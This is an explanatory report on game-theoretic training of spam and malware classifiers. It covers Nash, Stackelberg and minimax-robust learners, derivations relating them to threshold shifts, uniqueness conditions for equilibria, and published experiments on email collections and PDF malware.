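# How well equilibrium-trained classifiers perform on spam and malware data

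## The classifiers, the game and the email collections

A spam filter is usually a classifier, a program that computes a score for each incoming email from its contents and blocks the email when the score passes a threshold. A learning algorithm derives the scoring rule from a training sample of past emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. Malware detectors work similarly on program files. Most learning algorithms rely on future data following the same probability distribution as the training sample, so that whatever separated the two classes in the past will continue to separate them.

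Spam senders have an incentive to break that assumption. They write message templates, which networks of hijacked computers (botnets) fill in and send out, and they design the templates to get low scores from the filters in use. When a provider changes its filter, the senders may change their templates, so the mail a filter receives depends partly on the filter itself. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) proposes treating this contest as a mathematical game between a learner and an adversary who can alter future data, and using the learner's move at an equilibrium as the classifier. The training algorithm computes how the senders would rewrite the training emails and fits the classifier to the rewritten versions. Experiments are needed to show whether such a classifier does better on later mail than one fitted to the original emails, and interpreting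 those experiments requires knowing the rules of the game.

### The two players and their costs

Both players act on numbers, so each email first has to become a vector. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, use binary bag-of-words features. They split the text into tokens (mostly words), throw out every token that occurs only once in the collection, and give each remaining token its own position: 1 if the email contains the token, 0 if it does not. With a vocabulary of only *cheap, invoice, meeting, pills, watches*, the email "cheap pills, cheap watches" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Word order and repetition are lost. A linear classifier then consists of one weight per position, collected in a vector w, and the score of an email x is the sum of the weights of the tokens it contains, written w·x. A positive score means "spam". (The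 real vocabularies run to several hundred thousand tokens. The experimenters therefore compress the vectors before training, to as many numbers as there are training emails, which does not alter the solution.)

The learner, player −1, chooses w. The data generator, player +1, chooses an altered version ẋᵢ of every training email xᵢ. With labels yᵢ = +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and n training emails, the two players try to minimise these costs:

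Learner: θ₋₁ = Σᵢ c₋₁,ᵢ · ℓ₋₁(w·ẋᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ₋₁ · ½‖w‖²

Data generator: θ₊₁ = Σᵢ c₊₁,ᵢ · ℓ₊₁(w·ẋᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ₊₁ · (1/n) Σᵢ ½‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Each cost function is a weighted loss plus a regulariser, a term that penalises extreme choices. The factors c can weight some emails more than others, but in the main comparisons they all equal 1/n. The learner's loss ℓ₋₁ is high when the score has the wrong sign for the label. Raising the learner's regularisation ρ₋₁ penalises large weights more, so the classifier relies less on any single word and fits the training emails less closely.

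The data generator's loss ℓ₊₁ usually ignores the label and rises with the score, because every sender loses something when a filter blocks a message. The change penalty ρ₊₁ sets how heavily rewriting a message counts against the sender. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a spam email scores 2 and that its sender can lower the score to −1 by deleting four words. Under the logistic loss log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the score, the sender's loss falls from 2.13 to 0.31, a reduction of about 1.8. With binary features, deleting four words gives a squared distance of 4, so the sender incurs a penalty of ρ₊₁ × ½ × 4. At ρ₊₁ = 0.5 the penalty is 1 and the sender gains by deleting the words, but at ρ₊₁ = 2 it is 4, which exceeds the reduction in loss. If ρ₊₁ is very high, the data don't change at all and the game reduces to ordinary training.

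These two lines simplify the problem in several ways. The data generator is a single player representing all senders, both honest and abusive. In his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games*, Brückner (2012) justifies this by arguing that senders do not compete with one another, since a newsletter publisher and a spammer both want their emails delivered. The penalty for changing an email is also the same for both, although few people reword their private emails to get past a filter. The thesis treats the contest as a single round, although in practice senders and filters respond to each other repeatedly, partly because evaluating a repeated game would require playing several rounds against real senders. Finally, the altered emails ẋᵢ are only vectors used for training. They are not meant to predict particular messages, and the penalty does not guarantee that a sender could write a readable email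 with those features.

### Four ways to train the classifier

Standard training leaves out the data generator. The learner minimises θ₋₁ with every ẋᵢ equal to xᵢ, which assumes that senders either know nothing about the filter or do not care. The two standard learners in most comparisons are logistic regression, whose loss is log(1 + e⁻ʸᶻ), and the support vector machine (SVM), whose hinge loss max(0, 1 − yz) is zero when an email is on the correct side of the threshold by a margin of at least 1.

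Minimax-robust training goes to the other extreme. The learner looks for the w that does best against the most damaging permitted change to the data:

minimise over w: the maximum over permitted ẋ of θ₋₁(w, ẋ)

The adversary in this formula knows w and wants only to hurt the learner. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss is the other's gain, which is a doubtful model of spam. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, while a provider wants to catch spam and block almost no legitimate mail. These aims conflict but are not exact opposites. A learner who prepares for a purely malicious adversary may lose accuracy by guarding against changes that no sender would bother to make. However, the learner can use this model without knowing what spammers want, as long as it assumes some limit on what they can do.

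Two minimax-robust methods serve as baselines. The SVM for invariances, by Teo, Globerson, Roweis and Smola (2007), applies the hinge loss to the worst version of each training email within a permitted set of transformations. FDROP ("feature-deleted regularised optimisation problem"), by Globerson and Roweis (2006), lets the adversary delete up to a fixed number of features. The preprint of *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2011) uses FDROP and lets the adversary remove up to 25 tokens from each spam email and none from legitimate mail. The 2012 journal version replaces FDROP with an SVM for invariances with feature removal, again with a limit of 25. The 2011 Stackelberg paper also uses an SVM for invariances, but with feature scaling (shrinking or enlarging feature values) instead of removal. The label "Invar-SVM" therefore covers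 different adversaries in different papers, which matters when comparing their results.

Nash training models the data generator as a player with its own interests: a sender wants its messages delivered with as little rewriting as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (w*, ẋ*) from which neither player gains by moving alone: w* minimises θ₋₁ given ẋ*, and ẋ* minimises θ₊₁ given w*. Brückner and colleagues list four conditions under which it is rational to play an equilibrium: the players act simultaneously, so the sender does not know which classifier the learner has chosen; each knows both cost functions and both sets of possible moves; each minimises its own cost; and there is exactly one equilibrium. The last condition, which holds if the two regularisation parameters are large enough, matters because both sides may do arbitrarily badly if the learner plays one equilibrium and the senders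 another.

The same paper defines two Nash-trained learners. Nash logistic regression uses the logistic loss for both players. The Nash SVM replaces the hinge loss, which has a sharp corner, with a purpose-built "trigonometric loss", because the analysis needs a smooth function. This loss equals the size of the score when the score is far on the wrong side of the threshold and zero when it is well on the correct side. Near the threshold, a piece of a cosine curve joins the two parts smoothly. Because changing the loss could itself affect accuracy, the experiments also include an SVM trained with the trigonometric loss but no adversary, which separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the game.

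Stackelberg training, described in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), changes the order of play so that the learner commits to w first. The data generator then sees w and alters the data to minimise its own cost, θ₊₁. The learner anticipates this and picks the w that gives it the lowest cost after the alteration. If several alterations are equally good for the data generator, the learner prepares for the one that is worst for itself. The data generator knows the filter completely but still pursues its own interest. The learner no longer has to assume that the equilibrium is unique, but the computation is harder because each candidate w requires solving a second optimisation problem.

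Three versions of the Stackelberg game differ only in what the data generator minimises:

- With worst-case loss, the data generator's loss is the learner's with the sign reversed. The game is then zero-sum, and if the learner uses the hinge loss it turns into a form of the SVM for invariances. Despite its name this version belongs in substance with the minimax-robust learners.
- With linear loss, the data generator's loss is the score z itself. Senders gain as much from lowering a score that is already safe as from lowering one that would lead to a block. (With the hinge loss for the learner, this game is equivalent to an older method, the SVM with uneven margins.)
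- With logistic loss, the data generator's loss is log(1 + eᶻ), which flattens out towards zero as the score falls. Senders push hard on emails that the filter would block and have little reason to touch those that would pass.

In the experiments of 2011 the learner uses the logistic loss in all three.

It is debatable which order of play fits real spam better, and the inventors of the games have argued both sides. In their 2011 Stackelberg paper, Brückner and Scheffer warned that senders can probe a filter before they write their templates, and that a learner may then be ill-advised to play the Nash equilibrium. In a preprint on the Nash game from the same month, Brückner and colleagues call it usually pessimistic to assume that senders know the filter fully, since email providers do not publish all their defences. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*,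 point out a more basic problem that applies to both games, which is that the learner has to know the adversary's costs and options, while adversaries in security work try to conceal them. In the Stackelberg and Nash papers, the learner's knowledge of the senders consists of one loss curve and one number, ρ₊₁. The loss curve is at least a reasoned guess, but the value of ρ₊₁ does not come from spammers.

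### The email collections and the test

The papers of 2011 and 2012 share four collections of email, each in order of arrival.

| Collection | Emails | Distinct tokens | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | 169,612 | 541,713 | 1 June 2007 to 27 April 2010 | Mail of an email service provider |
| Mailinglist | 128,117 | 266,378 | 1 April 1999 to 31 May 2006 | Public mailing lists, with spam from Bruce Guenter's spam trap over the same years |
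| Private | 108,178 | 582,100 | 1 August 2005 to 31 March 2010 | The authors' own mail: newsletters, other legitimate mail and spam |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | 8 April to 6 July 2007 | Public test collection of the US standards institute NIST |

Some of the collections represent a working server's mail better than others. The spam in the Mailinglist collection comes from spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to attract spam. The legitimate mail comes from other sources, so a classifier may partly learn to tell the sources apart. The TREC collection covers three months, which gives senders little time to change what they send. The service provider's mail is closest to the situation the game models, and it covers nearly three years.

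The experimenters split the emails by time, because a random split would put old and new mail in both the training and test portions and hide the effect of changes over time. In the 2011 protocol, the oldest 4,000 emails of a collection form the training portion and all later ones form the test portion. The experimenters draw 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the training portion, train every method on those 400, and repeat the draw 20 times. They divide the test portion into 20 consecutive periods and measure each method in each period. For the ESP collection, the classifiers are trained on 400 emails from the start of the collection and then left unchanged for almost three years, over some 165,000 messages. Few providers would run a filter this way, but the design shows how quickly a classifier becomes outdated.

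The split exposes the classifiers to real drift, meaning any change in the data over time. It cannot show how senders would respond to these classifiers, because they were never used to filter anyone's incoming email. Some of the later spam surely reflects attempts to get past the filters in use at the time, but some of the change in both spam and legitimate email comes only from new products, correspondents and topics.

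The measure throughout is the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked emails that really are spam, recall is the share of spam that the filter blocks, and

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 200 of 1,000 emails are spam and a filter blocks 180 emails, 160 of them spam, its precision is 160/180 = 0.89, its recall is 160/200 = 0.80, and its F-measure is 0.84. A second filter that blocks 220 emails, 180 of them spam, has a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.90, and an F-measure of 0.86. The second filter has the better F-measure, although it blocks 40 legitimate emails and the first blocks only 20. Most email providers would prefer the first, since losing a business letter does more harm than letting an extra advertisement into the inbox. The F-measure also depends on the threshold. Two classifiers that rank all emails in the same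 order of suspicion can get different F-measures because one has a lower threshold.

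## What equilibrium training changes in a classifier, and when it should help

A lower threshold can raise the F-measure without improving the ranking of emails, and the mathematics of the prediction games gives a reason to watch for this. Both cost functions are explicit, so one can calculate how the data generator alters each training email and how the classifier changes as a result. The calculation shows how later mail would have to differ from the training mail for equilibrium training to help, but it can't show that the training works on real mail.

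### The direction in which emails move

Take a fixed weight vector w and equal cost factors of 1/n. The data generator's cost then splits into a separate problem for each email, which is to choose the altered version ẋ that minimises

ℓ₊₁(w·ẋ) + ρ₊₁ · ½‖ẋ − x‖²

At the minimum the derivative with respect to ẋ is zero. Writing ℓ′₊₁ for the slope of the loss,

ℓ′₊₁(w·ẋ) · w + ρ₊₁ · (ẋ − x) = 0

and therefore

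ẋ = x + τw, with τ = −ℓ′₊₁(w·ẋ) / ρ₊₁

The data generator moves every email only along the weight vector w. The change penalty is the same in every direction, but only movement along w alters the score, so perpendicular movement would add to the penalty without any benefit. Brückner and Scheffer prove this for the Stackelberg game when the data generator's loss is convex and smooth. The same formula gives the data generator's part of a Nash equilibrium, because the data generator also minimises its objective for a given w there.

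For example, suppose a classifier for the previous section's five-word vocabulary has the weights 0.5 for *cheap*, −0.5 for *invoice*, −1.5 for *meeting*, 1 for *pills* and 0.5 for *watches*. The squares of these weights add up to ‖w‖² = 4. The email "cheap pills, cheap watches" scores 2, and a legitimate email containing *invoice* and *meeting* scores −2. If ρ₊₁ = 4 and the slope of the loss is 1, then τ = −¼, and the data generator changes the spam email from (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) to (0.875, 0.125, 0.375, 0.75, 0.875). It removes a little of each spam word and adds a little of each legitimate word. *Meeting* changes most because its weight is the largest in absolute value.

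The proof assumes that every point in the feature space corresponds to some possible message. This is false for binary word features, because a sender can only insert or delete whole words. The squared distance also penalizes many small changes less than one large one. For example, changing four features by a quarter each incurs a quarter of the penalty for changing one feature completely. Brückner and colleagues expect that allowing the data generator such fractional changes will typically make the learner more defensive than it should be, though still less so than a minimax-robust learner.

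### Linear loss and the moved threshold

The linear loss ℓ₊₁(z) = z has a slope of 1 everywhere, so τ = −1/ρ₊₁ for every email, and every score falls by the same amount:

κ = ‖w‖² / ρ₊₁

In the example κ = 4/4 = 1, so the spam email's score falls from 2 to 1 and the legitimate one's from −2 to −3. The learner's hinge loss is zero only if each altered email lies at least 1 beyond the threshold on the correct side. Before alteration, spam must therefore score at least 1 + κ and legitimate mail at most −(1 − κ). With κ = 1, spam needs a score of at least 2, while legitimate mail only has to stay at or below zero. Brückner and Scheffer show that these are the constraints of the SVM with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor proposed in 2003 without any adversary. When the sender's loss is linear, the sender model therefore affects training only through κ, which sets how unequal the two margins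 are.

A further simplification is possible if the classifier has an intercept, a constant b that the learner adds to every score and can choose freely, without any penalty on its size. What follows is an original derivation and not a result from the papers. The score of an unaltered email is now w·x + b, and the data generator lowers it by κ as before. The learner minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ₋₁(w·xᵢ + b − κ, yᵢ) + ρ₋₁ · ½‖w‖²

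Substituting b′ = b − κ turns the expression into the cost function of a standard learner with intercept b′. κ depends on w, but for any w the learner can give b′ any value by choosing b. The solution is therefore the standard weight vector w₀ with b′ equal to the standard intercept b₀, so the Stackelberg-trained learner's intercept is b = b₀ + κ.

On real incoming mail, this classifier gives every email the standard classifier's score plus κ, which is equivalent to moving the standard threshold by κ so that more mail is called spam. Both classifiers rank all emails in the same order, and they disagree only on emails whose standard scores lie between −κ and 0. This holds for both the hinge loss and the logistic loss. It also holds for Nash training, because moving all training emails by the same vector changes the best-fitting intercept but not the weights.

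The classifiers in the papers have no separate intercept, so the learner cannot absorb the common shift in a constant and has to adjust the weights. For these classifiers with the hinge loss, the shift is therefore exactly equivalent to using uneven margins, not to moving the threshold. How much the two differ in practice depends on the data. A word that occurs in almost every email can act as a makeshift intercept, although regularisation penalises its weight like any other.

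### Logistic loss and unequal shifts

The slope of the logistic loss log(1 + eᶻ) is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 for very low scores to 1 for very high ones. The move is therefore

τ = −(1/ρ₊₁) · σ(z′)

where z′ is the score after the move. Since the move lowers the score by |τ|·‖w‖², the new score satisfies

z′ = z − κ · σ(z′)

The unknown z′ appears on both sides, so we have to solve the equation numerically. With κ = 1, the spam email that starts at 2 ends at about 1.23, because σ(1.23) is 0.77 and 2 − 0.77 = 1.23. The legitimate email that starts at −2 ends at about −2.11, because σ(−2.11) is only 0.11.

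| Score before the move | After, linear loss | After, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.02 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| −2 | −3.00 | −2.11 |
| −5 | −6.00 | −5.01 |

A sender with logistic loss changes legitimate mail very little, because most of it scores well below the threshold. In Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game with this loss, at ρ₊₁ = 4, the sender added an average of 14.6 words and deleted 17.6 per spam email, but added only 1.4 and deleted 1.6 per legitimate email.

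The same counts show the learner adapting. Brückner and Scheffer describe the number of changes as inversely proportional to the change penalty, but when they raised ρ₊₁ from 4 to 16, the additions per spam email fell only from 14.6 to 9.9, not fourfold. This is probably because w changed too. If senders can rewrite easily, large weights help the learner less. Doubling all the weights doubles the original scores, but it quadruples ‖w‖² and therefore κ. In the example, the spam email's original score would rise from 2 to 4 and κ from 1 to 4, and the score after the move would drop from 1.23 to 1.04. The legitimate email would still end further from the threshold, at −4.07 instead of −2.11. A Stackelberg learner thus has a reason to keep its weights small in addition to the penalty ρ₋₁. Raising ρ₋₁ can also shrink a standard learner's weights, so a comparison that sets the standard learner's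 ρ₋₁ too low may attribute an effect of ordinary regularisation to the game.

The logistic sender shifts emails by different amounts, and moving the intercept no longer reproduces the trained classifier exactly. But it can still restore the filter's original decisions, as another short derivation, original to this report, shows. If the classifier again has an intercept, and z and z′ are an email's full scores before and after the move, the equation above becomes z = z′ + κσ(z′). The right-hand side rises with z′, so the altered emails keep the order of their original scores. Because σ(0) = ½, an email that starts at κ/2 ends exactly at the threshold of zero. If the learner keeps the standard weights and raises the intercept by κ/2, the filter therefore blocks exactly those altered emails whose originals the standard classifier would have blocked.

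Suppose κ = 1 and a spam email has a standard score of 0.3. The sender lowers the score to −0.16, so the email passes. With the intercept raised by 0.5, the score starts at 0.8 and the sender lowers it to 0.24, so the filter blocks the email.

So if real senders behaved exactly as the equations describe, moving a standard classifier's threshold would recover all the correct decisions lost to their rewriting. An equilibrium-trained learner has different weights from a standard one because its loss depends on how far each email lies from the threshold as well as on which side. But against the modelled response, these weights can yield a higher F-measure than the standard classifier with a moved threshold only if, with a suitable threshold, they would also have done better on the unaltered mail. On real mail they might also protect against drift that the model does not describe, though no theorem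 guarantees this.

### When the Nash equilibrium is unique

One condition for rational Nash play is that there is only one equilibrium. In their 2009 paper on Nash equilibria, Brückner and Scheffer claimed that there is always exactly one, however weak the regularisation, if both losses are convex and smooth, one loss rises and the other falls as the score increases, and both regularisers are strictly convex.

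The proof used a matrix of second derivatives that describes how each player's incentives change when either player moves. The equilibrium is unique if this matrix is positive definite, meaning that vᵀAv is positive for every non-zero vector v. The proof split the matrix into two parts and showed that each had positive eigenvalues. Brückner and colleagues report in their preprint that Christian Kanzow, who became a co-author of the later work, noticed in 2010 that this is not enough. The matrix is not symmetric, and a non-symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues may not be positive definite. The sum of two such matrices can even have a negative eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has only the eigenvalue 1, yet v = (1, −1) gives vᵀAv = −8. Adding its transpose, with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1), gives a matrix with eigenvalues 12 and −8.

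The corrected theorem in the 2012 paper by Brückner and colleagues has stricter conditions. The two losses must have the same curvature at every score, and the regularisation must be strong enough. For Nash logistic regression a sufficient condition is

ρ₋₁ · ρ₊₁ ≥ n · Σᵢ c₋₁,ᵢ c₊₁,ᵢ

With equal cost factors of 1/n the right-hand side is 1, so the condition becomes ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ ≥ 1, with strict inequality for the Nash SVM. The bound rises if both players care mainly about the same emails and falls if they care about different ones. The proof works because the regularisation terms lie on the diagonal of the matrix and, when large enough, dominate the off-diagonal terms, which represent the effects of one player on the other.

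A learner who expects large changes to the data has to regularise strongly. At ρ₊₁ = 4 the condition requires ρ₋₁ to be at least 0.25, while at ρ₊₁ = 64 about 0.016 is enough. According to the paper, this is intuitive because a classifier should not fit the training emails closely if they are a poor guide to the future. The equal-curvature requirement is harder to justify by what spammers want. Nash logistic regression meets it by using the learner's loss for legitimate mail as the sender's loss for all emails. A sender's loss with a different curvature might well describe real spammers better, but the theorem would no longer guarantee a unique equilibrium.

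The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so Brückner and colleagues tested what happens beyond it. They drew 400 emails at random from the service provider's collection, ran two equilibrium-finding algorithms from random starting points, and measured the distance between the resulting weight vectors. They repeated this ten times for each combination of parameters, with ρ₊₁ set to 1, 4, 16 and 64. The algorithms agreed to within numerical accuracy when the parameters satisfied the bound, and still agreed when the parameters violated it by a factor of up to 4. Under larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. (The paper's text gives the factors for these failures as 8 and 16, but the plot's legend implies 16 and 64.) Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between runs does not prove that only one equilibrium exists, because a second one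 may be hard to find.

The same test confirmed that Nash training produces a different classifier, since the weight vectors of logistic regression and the ordinary SVM never coincided with the equilibrium. The distances ranged from 0.01 to 2, but they do not show whether Nash training in effect moved the threshold, shrank the weights or changed which words are important.

A Stackelberg learner does not need a unique equilibrium, but its training problem is generally not convex. The algorithm that Brückner and Scheffer use is guaranteed only to find a point that meets the local conditions for an optimum, so another classifier may do better on the game's objective.

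### When senders do not play the equilibrium

Even a unique equilibrium protects the learner only against a sender who plays it. The Nash-trained classifier is the best reply to one set of altered emails, and equilibrium does not guarantee how well it performs on any other set. The following costs are invented, with the learner's first in each cell and the sender's second.

| | Sender rewrites | Sender changes nothing | Sender sabotages the filter |
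|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 9, 6 |
| Filter B | 5, 1 | 1, 4 | 6, 7 |

Rewriting gives the sender its smallest loss under either filter, and Filter A is the learner's best response to rewriting. This pair of moves is the only equilibrium, and it gives the learner a loss of 2. If the sender changes nothing, perhaps because spam earns too little to justify the effort, the learner loses 3 with Filter A and 1 with Filter B. If the sender sabotages the filter even though this increases its own loss, the learner loses 9 with Filter A and 6 with Filter B. A minimax-robust learner would choose Filter B, because its largest possible loss is 6, compared with 9 for Filter A.

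Brückner and Scheffer acknowledged this weakness as early as 2009, noting that an adversary who accepts losses to harm the learner can make the learner lose more with Nash play than with minimax play. Minimax play still gives the learner the lowest guaranteed upper limit on its loss. In their 2011 paper, they warned that both players may do arbitrarily badly if the adversary departs from the equilibrium.

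This is a worst case, not a forecast. The learner's cost changes smoothly with the altered emails, so a sender who only roughly follows the equations causes a limited loss. But according to the paper, real spammers may follow rules of thumb based on past experience and experiments with the filter, and the theory doesn't show how closely such rules approximate x + τw. Stackelberg training also relies on the sender minimising the specific cost function the learner has chosen for them.

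### What the theory predicts for later mail

If the gains from equilibrium training come from modelling the game, they should depend on how the mail changes. Equilibrium training should bring no advantage when later mail follows the same distribution as the training mail, because it fits the classifier to alterations that never happen. Brückner and Scheffer use this argument to explain why their game-theoretic models show no significant advantage on the three-month TREC collection. Because they explained the result after seeing it, it supports the argument less than a successful prediction would, but researchers can run the same check on other collections. A clear gain on mail without drift would suggest that the standard learner had too little regularisation or a badly placed threshold.

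Equilibrium training should do some harm against a passive sender, who leaves the mail as it is. The training allows for a drop in spam scores that does not occur, so the classifier will block legitimate emails that score just below the standard threshold. Brückner and colleagues measured such a loss in simulation. The size of this loss matters to a mail provider because the provider cannot know in advance how much senders will change their mail.

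Finally, a standard classifier with a lower threshold should achieve part of any gain from equilibrium training. With a linear sender and a free intercept, it should achieve all of the gain. With a logistic sender, it can at least correct every decision that the modelled response made wrong. The baselines in the 2011 and 2012 papers don't include such a classifier. A direct test would add one and choose its threshold without looking at the test mail. A second test would use measures that depend only on how the learners rank emails. If an equilibrium-trained learner has a higher F-measure than the standard learner but ranks later emails no better, the improvement comes from the threshold, and a provider could get it by adjusting the standard learner's threshold instead of solving a game.

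## Simulated attackers who follow the model, and some who do not

Equilibrium training should help when senders rewrite their mail and do some harm when they don't. Laboratory tests can measure both effects because researchers control how the simulated sender behaves. Almost all such tests start from real emails or files but alter only the numbers the classifier takes as input, without checking whether the altered numbers correspond to an email that still sells anything or a file that still runs. These feature-space attacks show how a given kind of change affects a classifier, but not whether a sender could or would make that change.

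### A sender who follows the equations or does nothing

Brückner and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their preprint on the Nash game. The learner draws 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the training portion of a collection and fits both a standard and a Nash-trained classifier to them. The sender draws a different 400 emails from the same portion. A passive sender leaves them unchanged, while a Nash-playing sender solves the game on its own sample and replaces each email with the altered version from that equilibrium. The classifiers then sort the sender's emails. The researchers repeated this procedure 100 times per collection. Because both samples come from the same period, there is no drift, and any fall in the F-measure between the two conditions is due to the simulated rewriting.

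The table gives the average F-measures. The change penalty ρ₊₁ is 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Collection | Learners | Passive: standard | Passive: Nash | Rewriting: standard | Rewriting: Nash | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | Logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 | 72% |
| Mailinglist | Logistic regression | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 | 14% |
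| Private | Logistic regression | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 | 65% |
| TREC 2007 | Logistic regression | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 14% |
| ESP | SVM | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.928 | 0.939 | 59% |
| Mailinglist | SVM | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.976 | 12% |
| Private | SVM | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.936 | 50% |
| TREC 2007 | SVM | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.968 | 0% |

On the service provider's mail (ESP), rewriting lowers the F-measure of logistic regression from 0.957 to 0.912, while Nash logistic regression stays almost level at 0.924 and 0.925. The Nash-trained learner is therefore better by 0.013 if the senders rewrite and worse by 0.033 if they don't. If they rewrite with probability p, Nash training pays on average when

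p × 0.013 > (1 − p) × 0.033

which means p > 0.033 / (0.033 + 0.013), or about 72%. If rewriting and passivity were equally likely, the standard learner would average 0.935 and the Nash-trained learner 0.925.

The break-even values assume that the senders, as a group, rewrite either all of their spam or none of it. They are not the share of spam that has to change, because F-measures do not add up over individual emails. Some are also imprecise because the F-measures were published to only three decimals. The true value could be anywhere from 0 to 29% for logistic regression on TREC 2007, and from 38% to 63% for the SVM on the Private collection. The 72% figure is more precise, with a range of 70% to 74%.

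Even so, the results differ a great deal between collections. On the Mailinglist and TREC mail, Nash training guards against senders who rewrite their messages and loses at most 0.003 when the sender is passive. On the provider's mail and the experimenters' own, it helps on balance only if the senders rewrite at least about half the time, and usually more. The loss against a passive sender is largest on the provider's mail, the most realistic of the four collections.

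This experiment favours the Nash-trained learner because the sender minimises the same cost function, with the same change penalty, that the learner assumed in training. The sender also rewrites spam heavily. In a separate measurement on the provider's mail, the sender at the equilibrium of the logistic game added an average of 22.5 words to each spam email and deleted 31.2, counting fractions of words, but made fewer than two changes to the average legitimate email. A sender that made fewer changes would presumably do less damage to the standard learner and so raise the break-even point.

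In another respect, the experiment is lenient towards the standard learner. The sender computes its changes against the equilibrium classifier rather than the logistic regression that receives the mail, so some of the changes are ineffective. A sender who knew the real filter could probably push the filter's F-measure below 0.912. Nash training does not make the expected attack harmless either. On the Private collection, the F-measure of Nash logistic regression drops from 0.944 to 0.912 under the rewriting it was trained to withstand.

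These results also leave the role of the threshold open, because the comparison doesn't include a standard learner with a lower one.

### Full knowledge of the filter, at a fixed rate of false alarms

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) compares classifiers by how much of the malicious class each detects when it wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate class. Lowering the threshold doesn't improve this measure, so an equilibrium-trained learner can only score higher if its weights are better.

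The article compares four linear classifiers: a standard SVM, the SVM for invariances, the Nash SVM, and a new learner based on a randomised prediction game. In this game each player chooses a probability distribution instead of a single move. The learner picks average weights and how much to vary them, the sender picks an average altered version of each item and how much to vary it, and each minimises its own expected loss. Rota Bulò and colleagues randomised the game partly because a sender who is unsure of the exact filter gains less from each change. They also expected a learner trained against varied changes to cope better with an attacker who departs from the model.

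The simulated attacker knows the classifier completely. It lowers the score of every malicious item as much as it can within a limit on the total amount of change, and the experimenters raise that limit in steps from zero. Unlike the sender in the Nash game, it sees the classifier before choosing its changes, faces no penalty for changes within the limit, and has to change whole words.

In other ways the attack stays close to the assumptions. The simulated attacker still finds the most effective way to lower its score. It doesn't guess, copy other spammers or change its product. The experimenters also tuned all four methods against the same kind of attack that they used in the test, choosing the settings, including the change penalty, that gave the best average detection across all attack strengths on a validation set. A mail provider has no validation set of attacks that senders have not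 yet made. The search also tried unequal numbers of setting combinations: going by the printed lists, 5 for the standard SVM, 25 for the Nash SVM, 35 for the SVM for invariances and 100 for the randomised learner.

For the spam test, the experimenters used the TREC 2007 collection, with 1,000 selected words as binary features. They drew 1,000 training and 1,000 validation emails from the first 5,000 in order of arrival, and about 2,000 test emails from the next 5,000. The test therefore covers only roughly the first 13% of a three-month collection, so it involves little drift. They averaged the results over five repetitions and published them as curves, with almost no numbers in the text.

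Without an attack, all four classifiers detect nearly the same share of spam. As the attack grows stronger, only the SVM for invariances and the randomised learner hold up better than the standard SVM. Rota Bulò and colleagues call it surprising that the ordinary Nash SVM does not. In the preprint experiment on the same collection, the Nash SVM had beaten the SVM under rewriting, with an F-measure of 0.968 against 0.960. Its failure to do so here is what we would expect if the earlier advantage came from the threshold, but it doesn't prove this, because the two tests use different features, attacks and measures of success.

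A small example in the same article also suggests this. On artificial data with two features, adding an attacker to the training of a linear SVM mainly shifted the decision boundary towards the legitimate class, so the classifier flagged more items of both classes.

#### Even weights

The article attributes the result to how evenly each classifier spreads its weights. The SVM for invariances and the randomised learner had more even weights than the other two classifiers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a spam email contains ten suspicious words, and two filters each give it a score of 10 and block emails that score 5 or more. Filter A gives one word a weight of 4, another a weight of 2, and the other eight 0.5 each. Filter B gives every word a weight of 1. If the spammer removes the two words with the highest weights under Filter A, the score drops to 4 and the email passes.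 Removing any two words under Filter B leaves a score of 8, and the spammer would have to remove six for the email to pass.

The SVM for invariances trains against an adversary who may alter up to a fixed number of features, and on binary data the test attack does almost exactly that, so its success is little evidence that it can withstand an unforeseen attacker. The randomised learner's success is more interesting, because its modelled sender behaves differently from the attacker in the test. Random variation in the features favours even weights. If every feature varies independently by the same amount, the variance of the score is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 22 for Filter A and 10 for Filter B. But ordinary regularisation, which the standard SVM also had, penalises the same sum.

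A simpler explanation is the limit that Rota Bulò and colleagues place on the weights. To guarantee that an equilibrium exists, they restrict each average weight of the randomised learner to between −W and W, choosing W from 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1 along with the other settings. Such a limit, which the standard SVM lacks, forces a classifier to spread its score over more words even without a game. Comparing the randomised learner with a standard SVM under the same limit would show how much the game itself contributes. Rota Bulò and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had found a similar benefit from even weights by heuristic means, and they leave the connection between their result and the use of probability distributions as an open question.

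#### Malware in PDF files

The same four classifiers also had to detect malicious PDF files. The data consist of 5,993 malware samples from a public collection called Contagio and 5,951 harmless files from the web. Each of 114 features records whether a certain keyword from the file's internal structure is present. The simulated attacker may only add keywords, because removing parts of a malicious file might disable it. This makes the attack somewhat more realistic than the one on spam, although the experimenters still changed only feature values and did not build or run any files. (Later malware studies do test altered files that still work.)

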